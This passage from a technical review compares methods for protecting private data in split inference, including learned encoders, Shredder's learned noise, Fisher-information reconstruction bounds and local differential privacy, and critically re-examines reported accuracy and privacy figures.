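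Eye tracking provides a similar case. In *Privacy Enhancement for Gaze Data Using a Noise-Infused Autoencoder*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2025) compressed short stretches of eye movement with an encoder and rebuilt the signal with a decoder. They trained the pair to reproduce eye movements, without a simulated attacker. Before any noise was added, this processing reduced the share of 105 people whom a recognition system could identify from 81.9% to 34.3%. The average error in predicting where a person would look next also fell, from 1.82 to 1.17 degrees. The average fell because the largest errors, during rapid eye movements, became smaller, but the error rose slightly for most samples. Whether accuracy improved therefore depends on which movements an application needs to predict.

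### Lowering the dependence between picture and feature

An encoder trained against one simulated attacker may be specialised to that attacker. Other methods replace some or all of the simulated attackers with a general measure of how much the feature depends on the picture.

*NoPeek* uses distance correlation for this purpose. To calculate it, one takes a batch of pictures and measures the distance between every pair of pictures, then the distance between the corresponding pair of features. This gives two tables of distances. After subtracting the row and column averages from each table, one calculates how closely the tables match, on a scale from 0 to 1. If similar pictures always produce similar features, the score is high. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the network to minimise

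α₁ · (distance correlation between pictures and features) + α₂ · (task error).

The score is computed directly from a formula, so the designer doesn't have to train a second network alongside the encoder or have labels for a secret, although Vepakomma and colleagues also tried a version that lowers the correlation between the feature and a chosen trait, such as race.

In one experiment, NoPeek lowered the distance correlation from 0.6 to 0.22, with a much smaller relative loss of accuracy. On photographs of faces, a decoder trained on the protected features produced something close to an average face, while the network kept an accuracy of 0.82. Uniform noise also prevented reconstruction but reduced accuracy to chance. This comparison favours the encoder, because uniform noise is a simple baseline and noise-aware training can recover much of the lost accuracy. Distance correlation also describes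 a whole batch, so a low value does not limit what an attacker can recover from one picture. Later attacks on NoPeek have been more successful.

### Bounding mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the picture. It is zero only when the feature reveals nothing about the picture. Nobody can calculate it exactly for real pictures, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible picture. Researchers therefore minimise an estimate of an upper limit on it.

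Duan, Sun and colleagues, in *Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference*, train a generator g that guesses the picture from the feature. Their estimate compares how probable the true picture x is, given the guess, with how probable another picture x′ is, chosen at random. They assume that pictures vary around the guess with a normal distribution of variance 1, and under that assumption the estimate is the average of

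½ · (‖x′ − g(z)‖² − ‖x − g(z)‖²).

This estimate measures how much closer the generator's guess is to the right picture than to a random one. The generator is trained to guess as well as it can, and the encoder is trained to shrink the difference. The estimate is zero when the guess is no closer to the right picture than to any other. It is a true upper limit only if the generator is good enough, so a weak generator can make an encoder look safer than it is.

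Earlier methods based on mutual information mostly used a different limit, the variational information bottleneck, which pushes every feature towards the same fixed normal distribution. Duan and colleagues argue that this removes information indiscriminately, including what the task needs. They say their limit targets only the information that helps rebuild the picture.

Duan and colleagues tested their method, InfoScissors, with only one convolutional layer of the network's early part on the device, where undefended features are easiest to invert. The device also ran the network's last block, so the server never received the prediction. On CIFAR-10, InfoScissors reduced the structural similarity between reconstructed and original images to below 0.2 while losing less than 2% in accuracy. It did so against both a trained decoder and a search attack with full knowledge of the device's layers.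 Against the decoder, the noise and compression methods they compared lost more than 10% in accuracy and still gave less protection. The decoder had only 40 pictures to learn from in the main test, but the search attack needs no training pictures, so its failure is stronger evidence. Duan and colleagues also report that the defence held when the decoder had more pictures.

Text is harder to protect because a language model needs the words the user typed, and those are the words that must stay private. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) inserts a small trainable module after each of the four layers that run on the device. Each module compresses the feature for a word into 256 to 1,024 numbers and then expands it again. An attacker network is trained to recover each word. After every three updates to the attacker, the modules receive one update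 that balances the attacker's failure against the quality of the model's next-word predictions. In tests on medical, legal and airline texts, the modules reduced the recovery of sensitive words by 15% to 35%, while common words such as "the" remained easier to recover.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also prove that any fixed encoder that gives each distinct feature a different output removes no information, even if the attacker used in training performs badly. In their test of modules that only add a small learned change to the feature, the attacker used in training recovered about 50% of words, but a new attacker recovered more than 85%. Compressing the feature can remove information, but the width they chose does not guarantee this, so the protection depends on what the modules learned to discard. The vocabulary of these language models has about 32,000 entries, and the compressed feature's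 256 numbers can easily hold the 15 bits needed to identify one.

### Removing what the server does not use

*Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks* (Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs neither a named secret nor an attacker in training. The method relies on part of the feature usually having no effect on the output of the server's first layer.

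Suppose that layer only adds two numbers. If the phone's feature is (3, 5), the server gets 8. The phone could send (4, 4) instead, and the server would still get 8 but could no longer tell that the original numbers differed. The same principle applies to a real layer, which multiplies the feature by a matrix W with many rows and columns. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition of W, splits the feature into independent directions and gives each a number, sₖ, the factor by which W scales it. The phone first removes every direction with sₖ = 0, which doesn't change the prediction. It can then remove the remaining directions one at a time, starting with the smallest sₖ. Removing a component of size αₖ changes the layer's output by sₖ|αₖ|, so the phone can stop when the total change reaches a chosen limit. The provider trains the model beforehand to tolerate these removals.

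Samragh and colleagues tested a method that doesn't specify which traits to hide, using a network that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. They compared it with an encoder trained against an attacker that guessed gender. That encoder hid gender, but new attackers could still tell whether the person wore makeup or lipstick. The first method made gender, makeup and lipstick all harder to guess. It failed to hide two other traits, high cheekbones and an open mouth, because smiling people tend to have both, and no encoder can fully hide a trait that can be inferred from the answer it has to deliver.

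This test's conditions favoured the method. The phone ran all the convolutional layers and then kept only one component of the feature. For a yes-or-no question, that one number contains little more than the answer. A task with many possible answers needs more components, which can carry more private information.

### An encoder for brain signals

*NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) applies training against attackers to wearable headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. The headset summarises each stretch of recording in 17 numbers, such as the strength of the signal in different frequency bands. The service uses these numbers to tell whether the wearer is resting or doing mental arithmetic, but they also reveal personal traits. Different traits show up in different numbers, with gender most visible in the theta band and identity in the beta band, so deleting a few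 numbers can't hide them all.

The encoder takes the 17 numbers and the products of all pairs, 153 values in all, and produces a new feature. One network predicts the task label from this feature, and three others predict gender, age group and identity. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the training signal that passes from these three networks back to the encoder, which trains the encoder to make their predictions worse. Gomasta and colleagues then trained three new kinds of attacker on the finished feature and reported the most successful one for each trait. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight.

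| What the classifier predicts | Original 17 numbers | NeuroPriv's feature | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting or doing arithmetic | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.500 |
| Gender | 0.858 | 0.563 | 0.500 |
| Age group | 0.789 | 0.467 | 0.333 |
| Identity, among 36 people | 0.692 | 0.206 | 0.028 |

The encoder removed most of the information about gender with almost no loss in task performance. An attacker could still identify the wearer about seven times as often as by guessing.

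Gomasta and colleagues argue that uniform noise does worse because it disturbs useful and private numbers equally. Their noise experiment supports this only in part. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 hardly changed task accuracy, which went from 0.608 to 0.602, but it gave little protection, lowering identification from 0.718 to 0.594. The experiment divided the data differently, and its task accuracy was close to chance even before noise was added, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

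### Labels, attackers and weights

Most of these encoders need training examples labelled for the task, although the one for eye movements needed only the recordings. PAN's attribute attacker and NeuroPriv also need labels for each secret, so somebody has to collect the information that users want to hide, at least for the people in the training set. Deng and colleagues list the training aims of ten earlier defences, and about half of those aims refer to a specific private attribute. As Samragh and colleagues point out, if users later want to hide something else, the provider has to retrain the encoder and send it to every device.

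The designer also has to choose what kind of attacker to train against and how to weight privacy against accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried five or six values of λ₁, the weight on task accuracy, for each of four tasks. The best value was 0.2 for recognising human activity, 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.6 for driver behaviour and 0.7 for everyday sounds. They found no rule for predicting it. Part of the spread in best values may arise because the encoders for digits and sounds defended only against reconstruction. The errors in the loss also have different units, so the same weight can have a different effect on another dataset. For NoPeek, the right weight depends on the position and type of the layer that produces the feature.

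A poor choice can greatly reduce accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained an encoder whose privacy term pulls the features of different pictures closer together, and varied the weight on that term. They measured accuracy at classifying objects in CIFAR-10 and at predicting whether people had rated a face as attractive in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A higher reconstruction error means better privacy.

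| Weight on privacy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 reconstruction error | CelebA accuracy | CelebA reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 0.0822 | 95.2% | 0.1925 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 0.0843 | 96.9% | 0.1942 |
| 20 | 72.5% | 0.0854 | 90.0% | 0.1950 |
| 60 | 59.6% | 0.0887 | 86.7% | 0.2128 |

On CelebA, raising the weight from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by seven percentage points and barely changed the attacker's error. The system also adds noise, and the amount depends on the encoder, so the weight affects accuracy through both the encoder and the noise.

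Some designers try to avoid retraining the main model. Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning*, place a separate autoencoder between the device and the server. To train it, they find the regions of a picture that an attacker's network relies on but the server's network does not, and black out or blur them. The autoencoder then learns to turn the original picture's feature into the altered picture's feature.

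In the most successful case, the server's task was to detect lipstick and the secret was whether the person wore a hat. The server's accuracy rose from 84% to 85%, while the attacker's fell from 73% to 50%, which is no better than chance. At the same split point, but with blurring instead of blacking out and a different attacker design in training, the attacker's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%. When the method had to work without information about the secret, the server's accuracy in the first set-up fell to 49%. These tests used only 200 pictures, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to sampling error.

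A user who adds noise can increase protection by raising one parameter, with a predictable effect on ε. Most learned encoders can't be adjusted this way after training, and two training runs may give different levels of protection. Aziz and Komogortsev got most of their privacy from compression alone, but concluded that relying on the outcome of training made the protection too hard to evaluate and tune. They added noise to the compressed signal mainly to make the level of privacy adjustable.

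## The case for combining encoders with noise under a weaker guarantee

Local differential privacy is a demanding guarantee for a single query, because it limits how well the server can tell tea from coffee as well as one kitchen from another. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Carlini and colleagues that strong indistinguishability is incompatible with a useful feature, and concludes that designers must aim for a weaker guarantee. Deng and colleagues also consider ordinary differential privacy unsuitable for split inference.

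The weaker aim is usually to stop anyone who receives the feature from rebuilding the picture accurately. The server may learn that the photograph shows tea, as long as it can't recover the kitchen behind it. The designer then no longer has to add noise equally to every part of the feature, and can use training to find where noise harms the task least.

### Learning the noise for a fixed network

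Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Shredder*, leave a trained network exactly as it is and learn only the noise. This suits companies that don't want to alter a carefully built model. They start with a random vector n, as long as the feature, and add it to the features of training pictures. They then run the server's layers and adjust n to minimise

(task error) − α · Σ|nᵢ|.

The second term, weighted by α, rewards large noise, so training makes the noise grow in ways that the server's layers tolerate. Mireshghallah and colleagues measure privacy by the mutual information between the picture and the noisy feature, but calculating it at every training step would take too long, so they use the size of the noise as a stand-in during training.

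Once accuracy is high enough, they fit a Laplace distribution to the entries of n, store the distribution and the rank order of the entries, and discard n. They repeat this until they have 20 stored patterns. For each query, the phone picks a pattern at random, draws fresh numbers from its distribution, and arranges them in the stored order, so that the largest number goes where the largest learned entry was. Across six networks for classifying images and text, this method reduced mutual information by 74.7% and accuracy by 1.58%.

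Shredder has no ε, although Mireshghallah and colleagues call it "commensurate with differential privacy" because it uses Laplace noise. Laplace noise gives an ε only if its scale matches the sensitivity of the feature, but Shredder doesn't clip the feature and learns the scale of its noise in training.

The stored order weakens the protection further, because long lists of random numbers from the same distribution look much alike once sorted. With 1,000 entries, an attacker who knew the pattern could subtract each entry's expected value and remove more than 90% of the noise's standard deviation. There are only 20 patterns to try, so Shredder's noise would hide little from an attacker who knows everything except the random draws.

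In *Noisy Adversarial Representation Learning for Effective and Efficient Image Obfuscation*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues instead fix the noise and train the encoder to work with it, alongside a simulated attacker that guesses a private trait. They then train a new attacker on the trained encoder's features. The table compares the same network, split at the same point, with and without Gaussian noise.

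| Task and hidden trait | Task accuracy, no noise | Task accuracy, noise | Attacker's accuracy, no noise | Attacker's accuracy, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender; race hidden (FairFace) | 89.6% | 89.1% | 45.2% | 19.5% |
| Smiling; gender hidden (CelebA) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 94.5% | 57.8% |
| Living or not; exact class hidden (CIFAR-10) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 69.3% | 21.7% |

Noise reduced task accuracy by less than one percentage point and made the attacker much less successful. The CIFAR-10 result is close to the best possible, because an attacker who learns only whether the object is an animal or a vehicle can already name the class 20% of the time (six of the ten classes are animals and four are vehicles). These results are good evidence for combining encoders with noise, but Jeong and colleagues chose the noise level by experiment and offer no formal guarantee.

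### Metric differential privacy

One way to get a weaker guarantee is to let it depend on how different two inputs are. Metric differential privacy requires that, for any inputs x and x′,

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · D(x, x′)) · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S],

where D is a chosen measure of distance. Similar inputs remain hard to tell apart, while very different ones may be easy to distinguish.

This suits locations on a map. With ε = 1 per kilometre, moving a user by 100 metres changes the probability of any output by at most about 11%. Moving them by ten kilometres can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. The server can learn which part of the city the user is in without learning the address.

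*Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) uses a condition of this kind, called Lipschitz privacy, and notes that it still holds after post-processing and that privacy budgets still add under composition. The condition is weaker than the local definition of differential privacy, which gives all pairs of inputs the same protection however far apart they are. It is stricter than a definition that protects only neighbouring inputs, and *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) calls it stricter than differential privacy in this sense.

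For photographs, the difficulty is choosing D. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how much two photographs differ in content, so some designers measure distance between features instead. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, discuss a design that makes all features within a radius R of each other hard to tell apart, but object that R is hard to interpret. A user can't tell whether a given R covers only other photographs of the same face or photographs of strangers too.

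Hwang and colleagues share this objection and add a practical one. To turn a guarantee about features into one about pictures, a designer needs to know the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard, so in practice it is infeasible for large networks.

### A limit on reconstruction error

Maeng and colleagues avoid choosing a distance of this kind by limiting the attacker's error directly. They measure it as the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixel values. The calculation has four steps:

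1. Replace any operation in the device's layers that has sharp corners with a smooth one, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the feature.
2. Calculate the Jacobian, J. This is a table of how much each number in the feature changes when each pixel changes slightly.
3. Calculate the Fisher information matrix, JᵀJ/σ². Its entries are large when a small change in the picture moves the feature a long way compared with the noise, which makes the picture easier to recover.
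4. Average the diagonal of this matrix over the d input values. The result, dFIL, measures how much the feature reveals about the picture.

A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, then says that an unbiased attacker has an expected error of at least 1/dFIL. Unbiased means that the attacker's reconstructions average out to the true picture over many draws of the noise. The designer can choose a target and solve for the noise:

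σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · dFIL)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.

Real attackers are rarely unbiased, because they also use what they know about pictures in general. Maeng and colleagues therefore prove a second limit, which holds for any attacker:

average error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + P).

The term P measures the attacker's prior knowledge, and is large when the attacker could guess the picture well without seeing the feature.

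Suppose every input value follows a normal distribution with a known mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, so P = 1/0.05² = 400. If dFIL is 1, the limit for unbiased attackers is 1. But an attacker who ignores the feature and always guesses the mean has an error of 0.0025, far below that limit. The second limit is 1/401, which is just below 0.0025. When Maeng and colleagues tested this distribution, the second limit held against both an unbiased attack and one that used prior knowledge.

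Nobody knows P for real photographs, so Maeng and colleagues estimate it from samples. The estimate was reliable only after they had added noise to the pictures. When that noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the limit held on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but at 0.01 an attacker reconstructed CIFAR-10 images more accurately than the limit allows. Maeng and colleagues accept that the limit is only a "guideline" in such cases, although a lower dFIL still went with worse reconstructions.

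Training the encoder reduces the noise needed to reach a given dFIL. In *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022) added a layer that compresses the feature and a training term that keeps the feature large compared with the required noise. These changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 17.75% to 86.93% with a split in the middle of the network and a target of 1/dFIL = 10.

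In their 2023 paper, Maeng and colleagues also compare the approach with differential privacy by calculating how much noise each method needs to guarantee a chosen minimum error for an unbiased attacker.

| Guaranteed error | Accuracy with Fisher information | Accuracy with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 93.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 46.5% |
| 0.01 | 87.5% | 33% |

The gap is large, but the test favours Fisher information. Differential privacy limits every kind of inference, but the comparison measures only how well it prevents reconstruction. The formula that converts ε into a reconstruction error is also very conservative. For a guaranteed error of 0.00001, it gives ε ≈ 10 in a variant called Rényi differential privacy. The noise at that level reduced accuracy to 64.6%, and it probably makes reconstruction much harder than an error of 0.00001 suggests.

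### Traits, individual pictures and meaning

A guaranteed minimum pixel error doesn't prevent attribute inference, which can succeed with features too poor to reconstruct the image. Maeng and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

The limit is also an average over all pictures, so an attacker may reconstruct some of them more accurately than it suggests. No limit of this kind could hold for each picture separately, because an attacker who always outputs the same photograph is exactly right whenever that photograph comes up. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL on the device for each input, to detect those that reveal an unusual amount.

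Pixel error is also a poor measure of meaning. If an attacker recovers a photograph of a face perfectly except that every pixel is too bright by 0.3, the mean squared error is 0.09. That is higher than the errors in many tests of defences, yet anyone could recognise the face. An attacker could also get most of a picture wrong and still read the address on an envelope in one corner.

### Counting each direction separately

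Hwang and colleagues improve the limit by accounting for how the encoder treats different directions. A direction is a pattern of pixel changes, such as making the whole picture brighter. Encoders usually preserve some directions well and nearly erase others. The eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix measure how well the encoder preserves each one.

Let F be the average Fisher information matrix and S the matrix that describes the attacker's prior knowledge, so that P = Tr(S)/d. The two limits are:

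- 2023: d / Tr(F + S)
- 2026: (1/d) · Tr[(F + S)⁻¹]

The older limit adds up the information in all directions and then inverts the total. The newer one inverts first, which gives the smallest possible error in each direction, and then averages those errors.

If an input has two directions with eigenvalues of 1 and 100, an attacker with no prior knowledge has an error of at least 1 in the first direction and at least 0.01 in the second. The newer limit averages these two values, ½ · (1/1 + 1/100), to give about 0.5. The older limit is 2/(1 + 100), or about 0.02, because the well-preserved second direction dominates the calculation and makes the whole input look easy to recover. The two limits agree only when all the eigenvalues are equal.

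The higher figure is more accurate, but it shouldn't reassure a user whose secret lies in the well-preserved direction, because the attacker may recover that part with an error of 0.01 whatever the average is.

The same reasoning gives some encoders a limit above zero even without noise. As the noise shrinks, the eigenvalue of every direction the encoder preserves grows without bound, and the guaranteed error in that direction falls to zero. A direction the encoder discards has an eigenvalue of zero at any noise level, so the attacker has to rely on prior knowledge to estimate it. Suppose an input consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1, and the encoder sends only the first. The attacker knows the first number exactly and has an expected squared error of at least 1 on the second, so the limit, averaged over the two numbers, is 0.5. If the first number predicts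 the second well enough to leave a variance of only 0.01, the limit falls to 0.005.

This works only if the encoder discards the same directions for every picture. If the directions vary between pictures, the limit can fall back to zero. Estimates from sampled pictures also rarely give eigenvalues of exactly zero, so in practice the limit for a noise-free encoder depends partly on a judgement about which eigenvalues count as zero. Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as discarded when its eigenvalue is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. With a threshold of one hundredth, attackers beat some of the noise-free limits. A threshold of zero was always safe but gave very low limits.

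With the chosen threshold, the limits held in every test on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For simple linear encoders and normally distributed data, the best possible attack matched the limit exactly. For trained networks split in the middle or late, attackers did much worse than the limit allows. Hwang and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the limit doesn't account for some of the protection that depth provides or because the attacks were too weak.

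They also extend the limit to LPIPS, which compares two pictures by how a pretrained image network responds to them, and so comes closer to measuring meaning. The LPIPS limit also held, but it was usually loose and hardly changed as the encoder sent fewer numbers.

Because the size of an error is hard to interpret, Hwang and colleagues suggest comparing the limit on the error with its value when the attacker receives no feature. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions showed little of the original when the feature lowered the limit by less than 1%. Some handwritten digits were still recognisable at a 0.5% reduction. The average of all the sevens in the dataset looks much like any particular seven, so an attacker who learns only the label, which the server needs anyway, can produce a reasonable likeness.

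### Removing information before adding noise

InfoDecom, a system Deng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, starts from the idea that designers waste noise on information the task doesn't need. It first removes some of that information from the picture. As in JPEG compression, the device divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 frequency components. People rely on the broad shapes in the low frequencies to recognise a picture, but a network can often classify it from the finer detail. In the standard setting, the device discards the ten strongest components, which are mostly low frequencies, and keeps the other 54.

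The encoder then learns to classify pictures while pulling the features of different pictures closer together. Finally, the device adds Gaussian noise and sets the amount using FSInfo, a measure that the same researchers introduced in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025). Like dFIL, FSInfo comes from the Jacobian and gives a lower limit on reconstruction error. But it averages geometrically over directions, so eigenvalues of 1 and 100 count the same as two eigenvalues of 10. A direction that the encoder nearly erases can therefore offset one that it reveals.

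Deng and colleagues tested InfoDecom on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with ResNet-18, a standard image network, split after its first layer. They compared it with Shredder, NoPeek, noise calibrated to dFIL and noise calibrated to FSInfo alone, and report that InfoDecom had the best balance of accuracy and privacy on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, they also tested the system with one part removed at a time. Higher attacker error means better privacy.

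| Version | Accuracy | Attacker's error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without removing frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without pulling features together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Removing frequencies raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points, because the system then needed less noise to reach its target, and the attacker's error barely changed. This is the clearest support for removing information before adding noise. But taking away the noise lowered the attacker's error by only 2%, so the noise provided the formal limit and very little of the measured protection.

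Discarding more frequencies had a much larger effect. When the device kept 41 components instead of 54, the attacker's error on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.150 and accuracy fell to 69.1%. The same change reduced accuracy far more on CelebA, from 96.9% to 80.4%.

These tests used only a trained decoder as the attack, so they don't show how well InfoDecom would resist a search-based attack. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below the 92.7% that Maeng and colleagues report for an unprotected ResNet-18. Protecting an early split still lowers accuracy considerably, even after the redundant information is removed.

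### Shaping the noise to the task

Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, also let the task decide where noise goes, but they keep the full local guarantee. They use the Jacobian of the server's part of the network, which shows how strongly each direction of the feature affects the prediction. They calculate it from public data and a public model, and then protect each feature as follows:

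1. Stretch the feature in the directions that matter to the task and shrink it in the others.
2. Clip the result to a fixed size.
3. Add noise from a standard mechanism, with equal strength in every direction.
4. Undo the stretching and shrinking.

Suppose a feature has two directions, and the prediction depends mostly on one of them. The device multiplies the important direction by 1.8 and the other by 0.2, clips the result, and adds noise of size s to both. Undoing the scaling divides the noise by the same factors, which leaves noise of 0.56s in the important direction and 5s in the other.

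The guarantee holds because the mechanism in step 3 protects any two clipped features, and step 4 is post-processing that uses only public information. Clipping also makes the method useful, because without it, stretching the feature would raise its sensitivity and the extra noise would cancel the gain. Clipping distorts the feature, but in tests on CIFAR-10 images a tighter clip still gave higher accuracy because the reduction in noise outweighed the distortion.

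Ha and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 images with strongly altered brightness, using features of 64 numbers. They applied it to the Laplace mechanism and to PrivUnit2, which randomises the direction of a vector. Without noise, accuracy was 83.7%.

| Budget ε | Laplace | Laplace, reshaped | PrivUnit2 | PrivUnit2, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 16.1% | 22.3% | 37.5% |
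| 7.5 | 11.8% | 19.9% | 29.3% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 24.2% | 36.2% | 58.4% |

Reshaping helped at every budget, and at ε = 7.5 it raised PrivUnit2's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The reshaped Laplace mechanism also beat the Gaussian mechanism and PLAN, a method that adapts noise to the spread of the data, even though both use the relaxed definition with δ. When Ha and colleagues replaced the directions from the Jacobian with random ones, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

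Even so, the best result at ε = 7.5 is far below the accuracy without noise, and a budget that large guarantees very little privacy. At ε = 1, where the guarantee is stronger, the reshaped mechanisms are barely more accurate than guessing. People who favour limits on reconstruction can reasonably cite these figures in support.

The method did better on a simpler task, predicting a London household's average electricity use from its previous 16 days. At ε = 1, reshaping reduced the Laplace mechanism's typical error from 8.8 to 0.54 kilowatt-hours per half-hour. The error without noise was 0.07. An earlier method that trains its encoder on private data had a lower error than reshaping, 0.19. The earlier method's error hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 10, which suggests that it made little use of the individual household's data.

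## How far accuracy under noise varies between applications

Researchers who call accuracy under noise "unstable" may mean any of three things. Accuracy can differ between applications, as when noise that hardly affects digit recognition ruins a medical diagnosis. It can differ between privacy settings, because a smaller ε requires more noise. It can also differ between runs of the same system at the same setting, because each run draws new random numbers.

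Accuracy under noise can vary between applications, between privacy settings and between repeated runs. If it varies between applications, published results are a poor guide for someone planning a new one. Variation between privacy settings is expected, because more privacy tends to mean less accuracy. If accuracy varies between runs, a single test can mislead.

### Six mobile applications

Liu and colleagues made the boldest claim of instability, calling the accuracy of noise methods "seriously unstable" because it ranged from 12.8% to 96.7% across applications. They compared these methods with PAN, their encoder trained against simulated attackers, on handwritten digits, two collections of photographs, everyday sounds, human activity and driver behaviour.

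That range combines the results of three methods:

- Laplace noise on the raw data, at nine strengths
- Gaussian noise on the raw data, with a standard deviation of 40
- Laplace noise at nine strengths on the features of an ordinary network, after a standard compression step

The lowest figure may therefore come from heavy noise on a hard task, and the highest from light noise on an easy one. The lowest figure is also barely better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes.

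PAN's accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 99.8% across tasks and weights. The table shows its accuracy range on each application when Liu and colleagues trained it against reconstruction only.

| Application | Random guessing | PAN's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 83.1–99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10% | 70.5–89.3% |
| ImageNet photographs, five classes | 20% | 81.8–99.2% |
| Everyday sounds | 11% | 83.6–98.1% |
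| Human activity | 14% | 78.6–98.5% |
| Driver behaviour | 10% | 77.8–98.6% |

PAN's accuracy varied by 15 to 21 percentage points between settings within one application, while its best results on the six applications differed by only 10.5 points. Much of the variation in PAN's accuracy therefore comes from the choice of setting, and the same may be true of the noise methods.

The comparison is a poor test of noise in split inference, because two of the three methods add noise to the raw data instead of the shared feature. Liu and colleagues also scored the noisy raw data with a network with only fully connected layers, which probably lowered the accuracy of the noise methods. Such networks usually do badly on photographs even without noise, whereas PAN's encoder has convolutional layers.

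Liu and colleagues' privacy score has the opposite bias. For noisy raw data, it is the squared difference between the original and the noisy version, with no attempt to remove the noise first. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 scores 1,600, but in a patch of even colour an attacker could reduce the error to about 178 by averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours.

### A noise level borrowed from a vote

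Liu and colleagues report neither an ε nor a clipping bound for any of the noise methods. They took the standard deviation of 40 from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018), which used it for noise added to something quite different.

PATE protects training records. For the handwritten digits, it divides the private data among 250 networks, called teachers, and each teacher votes on the label of a public picture. The system adds Gaussian noise to each digit's vote count and releases only the digit with the highest noisy count. A new network, the student, then learns from these labels. Papernot and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 40, and a separate, noisier check to skip pictures on which the teachers disagreed.

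A vote with a large majority can keep the same winner under noise of this size. If 240 teachers vote for "seven" and ten for "one", noise of 40 on every count changes the winner at most once in about 9,000 queries. The noise also protects each training record, because a record belongs to one teacher and can change only one vote. The student was 98.5% accurate at ε = 1.97, against 99.2% for a network trained without privacy.

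Two CIFAR-10 pictures can differ in every pixel, so if pixel values run from 0 to 255, the Euclidean distance between them can be about 14,100. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, noise with a standard deviation of 40 then gives an ε of about 64,000 at δ = 0.00001, which is no useful privacy guarantee. Liu and colleagues' results with this noise therefore can't show how accurate a system with a useful privacy budget would be.

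### Four datasets under one procedure

A better test would keep the network and the procedure the same and change only the data. Ryu and colleagues came close to this. They took the device's layers from a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and kept them fixed. They then used noise-aware training to fit the server's part to each of four datasets: house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two collections of natural objects (STL-10 and CIFAR-10). Each task had ten classes and used 32-by-32-pixel colour images.

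They split the network after its first, second or third convolutional layer, varied ε from 0.1 to 5,000, and averaged accuracy over five runs. The table shows the accuracy lost at ε = 200 as a share of accuracy without differential privacy.

| Dataset | Split after layer 1 | Split after layer 2 | Split after layer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Traffic signs | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
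| STL-10 | 5.1% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 13.5% |

The datasets rank in the same order at every split point. Each dataset has thousands of test pictures, so chance can't explain a difference as large as the one between house numbers and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that applications differ in how much accuracy they lose under the same procedure.

Ryu and colleagues' headline figures are average accuracy losses of 0.476% for house numbers, 2.066% for traffic signs, 5.021% for STL-10 and 12.454% for CIFAR-10. They say they used ε = 200 for the first two datasets and ε = 500 for the others, the largest budgets they tested at which reconstructed pictures still looked meaningless. Their separate results for the three split points at ε = 200 average 0.92% for house numbers and 2.95% for traffic signs, so the headline figures for those two seem too low. The datasets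 rank in the same order either way.

On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy loss was still 13.1% at ε = 5,000, where the standard deviation of the noise is less than a thousandth of the clipping bound. Most of that loss must come from other parts of the procedure, such as clipping or retraining the server's layers.

The small losses on the other datasets also came with very weak privacy guarantees. At ε = 200, the evidence for privacy is that one reconstruction attack failed, and Ryu and colleagues judged that failure partly by eye.

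### The privacy setting

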